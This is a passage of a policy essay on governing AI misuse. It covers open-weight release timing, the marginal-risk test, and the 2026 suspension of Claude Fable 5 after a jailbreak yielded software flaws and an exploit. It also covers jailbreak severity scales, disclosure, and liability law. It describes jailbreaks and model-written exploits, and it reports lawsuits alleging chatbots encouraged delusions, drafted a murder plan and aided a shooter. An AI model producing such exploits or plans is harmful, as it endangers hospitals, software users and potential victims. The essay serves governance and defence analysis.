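The objection is therefore right that a determined attacker can eventually get similar help elsewhere. But "eventually" matters, because hosted safeguards give defenders time to prepare. Suppose that defenders can halve the danger from a new capability every h months, and that an open-weight model with the same capability arrives after L months. Then

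share of the danger left = 2^(−L/h)

If software companies halve the danger every two months, a quarter of it remains after a four-month delay. If pandemic preparation takes five years to halve the danger, about 95% remains after the same delay. These halving times are made up, but the real ones probably also differ by a large factor.

In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new model to find flaws and then send fixes to millions of computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and better techniques for directing them. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's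 weights in August, up-to-date copies of Firefox no longer had those bugs for attackers to find.

Firefox remained vulnerable despite this head start. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each. The attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 was spent, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Months of early access can remove many old flaws, but developers also have to deliver each new fix to users within days or hours of publishing it.

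Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and had caused little visible harm more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it.

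His comparison leaves out the delay before open-weight models gained the capability. During that time, as the programming blog jyn.dev points out, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were finding and fixing flaws. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release in August is therefore weak evidence about what an equally capable model would have done in April, when most of that work hadn't started.

Biological vulnerabilities can't be patched as quickly as software. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, even though their developers knew which virus they were fighting. In four months, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers, but governments could not develop vaccines against unknown threats or improve the ventilation in most public buildings.

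A delay still has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose an unguarded model adds a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. Keeping the capability from attackers for four months then avoids about 33,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 4/12 × 10 million). That would justify considerable inconvenience for honest users, but the full 1% yearly risk applies once an equally capable open-weight model appears.

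### The marginal-risk test

Before deciding whether to restrict open-weight models, we need to know how much danger each one adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They ask assessors to name a specific threat, consider the existing risk and defences, and then give evidence of what the model changes. They found that research up to then was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

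Comparing a model with what is already available prevents people from blaming it for information that any library holds. Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable 5. But the result depends on what counts as already available. GLM-5.3 adds little compared with Mythos Preview, but only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. The right comparison for an ordinary criminal is with the best model he could get, taking into account how difficult it would be to jailbreak.

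The test also has a weakness when developers apply it repeatedly. Let R₀ be the yearly risk of a catastrophe before any of these models existed, and R₁, R₂ and so on the risk after each release. The marginal risks add up to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

Suppose regulators allow any release that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and ten releases in a row add 0.15 points each. All ten pass, and together they raise the risk by 1.5 points. Developers of hosted and open-weight models can also cite each other to justify adding risk. A hosted developer can relax its filters because an open-weight model already answers the same questions, and the next open-weight developer can then point to the relaxed filters.

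Measuring each model's risk against the level on a fixed date, such as January 2024, would show the total increase. But if regulators used only that measure, they might ban a model that is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download, which would protect nobody. It makes more sense to set a limit on the total and use marginal risk to decide which releases to restrict as the total approaches that limit. Better defences would lower the total and leave room for more releases.

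### Restrict, filter or defend?

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defends open-weight models by arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who heads the organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Delangue's point holds for organisations that install the system, but hospitals are often slow to install new systems.

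Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are a greater danger, since they could harm innovation and liberty. It also notes that some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell closed models. Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. According to AISI, users can keep their data private, rely on a model that nobody can withdraw, and do safety research that requires the weights.

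Restrictions also have to come early. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and thinks export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without its weights. Both developments weaken the common objection that attackers would simply use Chinese models if the United States restricted its own developers.

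Other Chinese developers have reduced their models' offensive abilities before release. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". Cyber skills are also harder to remove this way than knowledge of virology. Z.ai instead let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. That is enough time to warn the vendors of vulnerable software, but probably not enough for most of their customers to install the patches.

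Governments can't recall GLM-5.3, so they have to invest in cyber defence whatever they decide about future models. Longer staged releases would make that investment more effective, because defenders can do a lot with a few extra months. In biology, a few extra months achieve little and the worst outcome is irreversible, so there the case is much stronger for withholding a dangerous model's weights unless the developer can show that the capability is missing and hard to restore.

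## What should happen when a jailbreak is found?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but the developer of a hosted model can patch it, limit who uses it or switch it off within hours. The right choice depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous one was.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, a week after a presidential executive order on the security of advanced AI. That Friday, the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

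On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

Nobody seriously disputes these events, or that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. People disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker. Anthropic says that in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. It also says all eight of the other models it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

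The tests show that other models can match what Amazon's researchers obtained, but they do not show what the same technique could obtain from Fable 5 on a harder target. To find out, testers would have to try it on flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but does not report such a test.

The government's side reached the public mostly through unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which draws on reporting by Axios, describes complaints that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government could set up the clearinghouse that might have approved it, and that the company knew someone might get past the safeguards. One official said Anthropic "took the wrong fork" every time it had a choice.

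These are complaints about Anthropic's conduct, and neither shows that the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected jailbreaks. It also says it worked with the US government to test the safeguards in the weeks before the release. That is compatible with the officials' complaint, since the government could help test a model without approving its release.

About 100 security experts signed an open letter against the ban. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company filled the gap with GLM-5.2 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at an AI security start-up, organised the letter. In an interview, he called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs, but not uniquely good, and he thought its real strength was writing working exploits (Hendrix, 2026,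 *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). This slightly weakens his case, because Amazon's researchers got an exploit out of Fable 5, although a simple one.

Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases also warrants caution. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI independently verified the figure. Anthropic itself says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company gives no rate for the extra false positives the new classifier causes.

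### Two severity scales

Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework and invited comments until December 21. Each scale has four dimensions, and the two sets are similar.

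| What the dimension measures | Anthropic's CJS scale | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Highest if the jailbreak gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 if it adds nothing, 3 if the model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Range of uses | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
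| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work | 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can automate an attack |
| Ease of finding it | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, highest if it is public | 0 if it takes great expense or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the lowest and highest levels. Help with a textbook database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0, and a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

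The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can't lower. Anthropic allows them to raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

The Forum groups its dimensions into severity (the capability gain and its range) and likelihood (ease of use and discovery), then adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, the capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can be, and the Forum advises against relying on the framework while it is still collecting comments.

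The bottom of the Forum's capability dimension compares the jailbroken model with other tools, while the top compares it with a model that has no safeguards. A jailbreak that completely unlocks a weak model could therefore qualify for both the lowest and highest scores. Presumably the lower score should apply, since attackers already have tools that are just as good, but the Forum would do well to settle this in the final version.

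### Scoring the Fable 5 jailbreak

The Amazon case is a good test of Anthropic's scale because the dispute led Anthropic to propose the scale. The judgements below rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

| Dimension | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit |
| Breadth | Low, but above 0 | It exposed several flaws, but there is no evidence that it worked for very different attacks |
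| Ease of weaponisation | Uncertain, probably in the middle | The model wrote one exploit, but Anthropic doesn't report how much skill or how many attempts this took |
| Discoverability | In the middle | The technique wasn't public, but the government knew of it within three days of the release |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the result is CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "informational". None of the listed reasons for raising the level clearly applies. Anthropic described the flaws in June as minor and already known, and it had a fix within weeks. Nothing published shows that the technique became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

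The result therefore depends entirely on the first row, where the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. If someone used the technique to find even one flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. An independent assessor should spend most of the available time on the first row.

### What the scales miss

Both scales compare a jailbreak with tools that exist on the day of the assessment, so ratings tend to fall over time. Suppose a jailbreak of a hosted model rates high in July, and in November somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The rating falls to zero, although a hospital with unpatched software is no safer. The developer can correctly infer from the new rating that patching the jailbreak will no longer prevent much harm. But a government that tracks only these ratings could conclude that the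 danger is falling when it has just become impossible to contain. Each rating should therefore include its date and list the tools used in the comparison.

Adding the scores can also hide important differences. Under the Forum's framework, scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 have the same total as 1, 1, 2 and 2. The first set might describe a jailbreak that lets a government unlock everything a model can do at great expense, and the second a jailbreak that gives many amateurs slightly better help. The Forum's extra weight on capability gain may separate the two, but an assessor should still publish all four scores.

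Software security had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score alone doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines on these scores. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Neither jailbreak scale has a dimension for what an attacker could reach or whether criminals are already using the technique.

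The people who write the scales also have an interest in the results. Anthropic drafted its scale within weeks of the suspension, and the scale gives the jailbreak behind that suspension the lowest possible rating. That rating may well be correct, but few people would trust a company to rate an incident on a scale it wrote afterward. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body manage the scale, such as the security foundation OWASP, which is developing a broader AI scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that OWASP project. Moving the scale would not be enough if developers still assigned the scores, so outsiders also need to be able to challenge individual ratings.

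Finally, both scales cover only cyber misuse. An older score from the security company 0DIN includes chemical and biological threats, as Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of subjects for which the jailbreak works, and F how completely the model answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and gets answers that are 80% complete scores 6.95.

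This score doesn't fall when other tools improve, but it doesn't measure uplift. A jailbreak scores 3.65 if it gets complete answers but works on only one of five vendors and one of ten models and can't be adapted to other subjects. It gets the same score even if a library book contains those answers.

Adapting the newer scales to biology would require changing their criteria. Anthropic's top score for capability gain requires help that is useful to experts as well as novices. In biology, a jailbreak that lets novices do what experts already can might be the greater danger, because there are many more novices than experts. Ease of weaponisation would also have to account for laboratory work, which no jailbreak can do for the attacker.

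### From no action to recall

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the developer may only need to record it and test it on harder tasks. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and leaves such cases to a platform's ordinary policies.

Most other jailbreaks call for a patch, which has drawbacks too. According to Anthropic's own analysis, Amazon's technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, the new classifier prevented almost no harm and wrongly blocked more of programmers' requests. The patch may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic because it helped end the suspension, but that is a political benefit rather than a gain in safety.

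The developer can then restrict access until it has a fix, either by limiting the model to verified customers or by sending a whole category of requests to an older model. Limiting access by customer is more reliable, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may also stop the system from recognising which requests belong to the category.

A recall makes sense if the extra damage from leaving the model available is greater than the value of its honest use. Suppose a jailbreak would cause $2 million of damage a day, honest use is worth $5 million a day, and the developer needs ten days to patch the model. A recall during those ten days would prevent $20 million of damage but cost $50 million in lost use. If verified customers account for 80% of the value of honest use, limiting access to them would cost only $10 million, and it would prevent nearly all of the damage if attackers can't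 get verified.

The answer changes if the jailbreak could contribute to a pandemic. If it adds a 0.01% chance each day of an outbreak that kills ten million people, leaving the model available results in 1,000 expected deaths a day. A developer with good evidence of such a jailbreak should switch the model off and investigate afterwards.

In the Fable 5 case, the directive restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, so the restriction became a recall. The directive also covered Mythos 5, although the reported technique bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Suspending Mythos 5 took a tool away from defenders without blocking the technique that Amazon had found. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*, even the National Security Agency lost access, while Anthropic could keep developing stronger models in private.

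Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, but the evidence largely supports it. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested for its trends report, which predates Fable 5. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but a rule against even one narrow jailbreak would still have applied to that model.

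A brief suspension is easier to defend. Officials who hear of a jailbreak may not know whether it is trivial or disastrous, and it could be reasonable to suspend the model for a day or two while they find out. But Anthropic says that by the evening of June 12 it had found that other public models could do the same. Government testers could have checked this quickly, since they had access to the other models. Unless the government had evidence that it hasn't published, an 18-day suspension is hard to justify.

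Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. It has also promised to start countermeasures immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These promises are useful, but Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks qualify as most severe.

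### Who should be told?

Anthropic said on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive. The company therefore had to guess which problem the government wanted it to fix. A better process would send the same report to the developer and the government at the same time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that among the leading developers only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers who report jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Since the suspension, Anthropic has also run an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing,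 but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

At other companies, a researcher may never hear back from a person. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies have a reason to ignore such reports, because a written record could later help prove negligence in a lawsuit. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better reporting, but anyone can easily check that the reporting channels are missing.

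The case for secrecy is strongest before a patch exists, since publishing a working jailbreak gives it to every attacker at once. But attackers can still find it themselves. If there is a 1% chance each day that one of them does, the chance is 13% over two weeks and 60% over 90 days. A developer that can patch a hosted model in two weeks therefore shouldn't get the few months that software companies have traditionally had to fix a flaw before disclosure. It should still have a deadline, because without one it has little reason to hurry.

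Researchers still have a reason to withhold the exact prompts after a jailbreak is patched. A software update removes a flaw from the updated program, but a jailbreak may still work on another company's model or on the same company's next one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. The public would then learn which models failed, how badly they failed and how long the repair took, without getting a working attack.

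They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them on a common scale, alert all affected companies at the same time and publish statistics on repair times. They would model it on CERT/CC, a centre at a US software institute that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. It depends on developers choosing to take part, and a company that ignores emails about chemical weapons may also ignore a clearinghouse.

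## Who is responsible when imperfect safeguards fail?

A developer that patches a jailbreak quickly may still face a lawsuit from someone harmed before the patch. If no safeguard can be perfect, a court can't treat every failure as proof of carelessness. It has to decide which precautions were reasonable, unless the law holds the developer liable regardless of how careful it was.

Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak that has been public for three weeks to get a hosted model to write an exploit. He uses the exploit to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient is injured because her doctors can't see her records. The criminal is plainly responsible, but nobody can find him, so the hospital and the patient sue the developer.

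### Was the developer careless?

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US law already requires AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A developer that breaches this duty is negligent. The patient's claim fits the duty better than the hospital's, because the duty often doesn't cover lost revenue alone.

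Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that courts should treat a failure to red-team the same way, and that safeguards are unreasonable if they are easy to get around and the developer could feasibly have built better ones. A plaintiff could cite FAR.AI's minimal standard as evidence of what is feasible.

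Some judges and scholars compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In a version of the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, and P₀ and P₁ are the chances of the loss without and with the precaution. Suppose that blocking the public jailbreak would have cost $1.5 million, including the harm to honest users from extra refusals, and would have cut the yearly chance of a $20 million attack from 15% to 3%. The patch would have prevented $2.4 million in expected losses, so failing to make it was negligent. But if criminals could get nearly the same help from an open-weight model, the patch might have cut the chance only to 14%. It would then have prevented $200,000 in losses, and leaving it out would have been reasonable.

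*Operational Agency* points out that a plaintiff can use the developer's internal risk assessments to supply the probabilities and losses that courts otherwise have to guess. This creates a bad incentive, because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The incentive is probably weak for standard tests, because skipping them is evidence of negligence. It is stronger for risks that no other company has studied, because a court has no accepted practice to compare the developer's conduct with.

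### Did the criminal break the chain of causation?

The developer can argue that the criminal's decision to attack the hospital, not the developer's own carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that US courts now tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable. It is hard to claim that misuse was unforeseeable when developers, including Anthropic, say they expect jailbreaks.

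A developer could reply that it expected jailbreaks in general but could not have foreseen this one. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), some scholars think courts should ask only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't settle how to divide blame among several parties. In the hospital case, the jailbreak had been public for three weeks, so the developer would struggle even if the court asked whether it could have foreseen that specific jailbreak.

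*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer using this defence would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. To decide the last point, the court would again have to consider whether the developer took reasonable care. The first two conditions give developers a reason to check users' identities and keep records.

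The defence could still succeed. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought it would harm society to impose such liability. Courts in different states could therefore rule differently on the same jailbreak.

The patient also has to show that the model made a difference. If the criminal could have written the exploit without it, the developer's carelessness didn't cause her injury. She may never learn that he used AI.

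### Is the model a defective product?

The patient could instead claim that the model's design was defective. US courts usually ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. She might argue that an output classifier like the ones competitors use would have stopped the exploit. This resembles a negligence claim, but it focuses on the model rather than on how careful the company was.

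It also requires the court to accept that a hosted model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that US courts mostly didn't treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the early chatbot cases that Ramakrishnan cites, concerned a young user's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot's design go forward. The ruling came before any trial, so it did not establish that the company was liable.

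### What the current lawsuits are about

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Many concern harm to the user, such as suicide. Others concern harm a user did to someone else, which is closer to the hospital case.

A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, and the two estates sued OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's behaviour caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

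The family of a victim of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about his weapons and the busiest times at the student union. The family accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn the public. OpenAI answers that the chatbot gave factual information available from many public sources (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). This is a legal version of the uplift argument, which holds that a model didn't cause the harm if it added nothing to what a search engine offers. OpenAI also says that it could not have known the gunman's plans (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026).

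That reply would be harder to make if a chatbot tailored its help to the crime. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the separate question of whether a developer must warn the police about a user. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 of them. The plaintiffs include victims' families and the government of British Columbia. They say that two employees who reviewed the attacker's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a report.

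Therapists must sometimes warn people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI argues that this duty does not apply to it because it is not a licensed psychotherapist, and some legal scholars also doubt that the duty applies. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado says a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" a therapist has with a patient, and Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University points out that AI companies lack therapists' training and professional accountability (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*).

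If a court based OpenAI's liability on what its employees knew, a company that never reviewed suspicious accounts could face less liability than one that did, unless the court also required companies to review them. A broad duty to report, however, would encourage companies to protect themselves by sending the police thousands of names.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, which a widow in the Florida litigation disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If courts accepted this defence broadly, it could block many claims before anyone examined the safeguards. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to consider on December 17 whether the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in British Columbia and whether to unseal records.

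None of these cases depends on a jailbreak like the one in the hospital example. They will help settle whether a chatbot is a product and when its developer owes a duty to strangers, but probably not how robust a filter has to be.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product. Its preamble, in the Council's published text, includes AI systems that customers use through the cloud. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product will therefore not work under the directive. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification can bring one under the new ones.

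Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The hospital could not claim, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property and data used for professional purposes.

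Several rules would help the patient:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of such technology.
- The developer can't reduce its liability for a defective product by blaming a third party. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

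The patient would still have to show that being open to jailbreaks makes a model defective. One factor under the directive is "reasonably foreseeable use", which according to the preamble includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's example is a machine operator's lapse of concentration, which is very different from a deliberate attack on a hospital. The preamble also limits foreseeable use to lawful behaviour when it discusses obvious malfunctions. The developer could add that the preamble excludes information and "mere source code" from the definition of a product, and that the exploit was only code. The patient would answer that her complaint is about the AI system that wrote the exploit. Courts will have to decide which reading is right.

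A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defense could cover a completely new kind of jailbreak, but not one that had been public for three weeks. Because the developer can update a hosted model at any time, it also remains responsible for defects that appear after release if it fails to supply a necessary safety update. The law thus gives developers a strong reason to patch quickly.

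The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. So if a hobbyist removes an open-weight model's refusals and gives the altered copy away, the patient may have nobody to sue under these rules.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new legislation, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, says the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The hospital's position supports the case for new legislation, because the new product rules give the hospital no claim and it has to rely on national laws that may require proof of fault.

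### What the safety laws require

Lawsuits come after the harm, but the EU's AI Act and newer US state laws impose duties on developers of the most capable models beforehand.

| Rule | Required robustness | Testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No stated level, but developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Adversarial testing, with records | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
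| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | "Sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaks, with no number | Model evaluations, usually including outside evaluators | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | No stated level, but developers must publish and follow their own safety framework | Developers disclose how they test and how far they use outside evaluators | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
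| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours |

None of these rules sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum amount of effort needed to find a jailbreak. The Code of Practice comes closest, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what "sufficiently" means. California's law mainly makes companies keep promises they wrote themselves, which could reward a company for promising little.

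The reporting duties also leave gaps. California's law targets catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The hospital attack would probably not count, and neither would a dangerous jailbreak that a researcher found before anyone used it.

These laws can still affect lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that US courts treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but usually don't treat complying with one as a complete defence. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act might therefore help the patient, but a breach of the voluntary Code would not trigger the presumption by itself.

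### Six ways to change the incentives

The table shows how six policies would likely affect developers. These predictions are based on the incentives each policy creates, since nobody has tested most of the policies on AI companies.

| Policy | Effect on testing | Effect on disclosure | Effect on over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | More, because preventing harm saves money | Less, if reports help plaintiffs | More |
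| Safe harbour for meeting a standard | Enough to meet the standard | More, if the standard requires it | Less, if the standard limits false positives |
| Mandatory audits | More of whatever auditors check | More, at least to auditors | More, unless auditors count false positives |
| Compulsory insurance | More, if it lowers premiums | More to insurers, not necessarily to the public | More, if premiums depend only on harm |
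| Limits on release above a capability level | Less effort to find abilities near the limit | Less near the limit | Little, for models below the limit |
| Protection for good-faith red-teamers | More, because outsiders may find what the company missed | More | Slightly more, through hasty patches |

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues for strict liability because victims often can't prove negligence. A developer would then pay even for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so it would keep looking for better safeguards. But Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because negligence rules take more account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a cybersecurity feature earns its developer $5 million, saves other people $50 million and enables $10 million of crime. Society gains $45 million overall, but under strict liability the developer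 loses $5 million and would withdraw the feature.

Neither kind of liability works well for a catastrophe. If a pandemic caused $100 trillion of damage and the responsible company was worth $100 billion, it could pay at most a thousandth of the cost. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role* therefore proposes wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Courts could impose them for smaller harms that reveal a risk of catastrophe. A weakness acknowledged in the online discussion of the proposal is that companies might then concentrate on preventing the small, visible accidents without doing much about the large risk.

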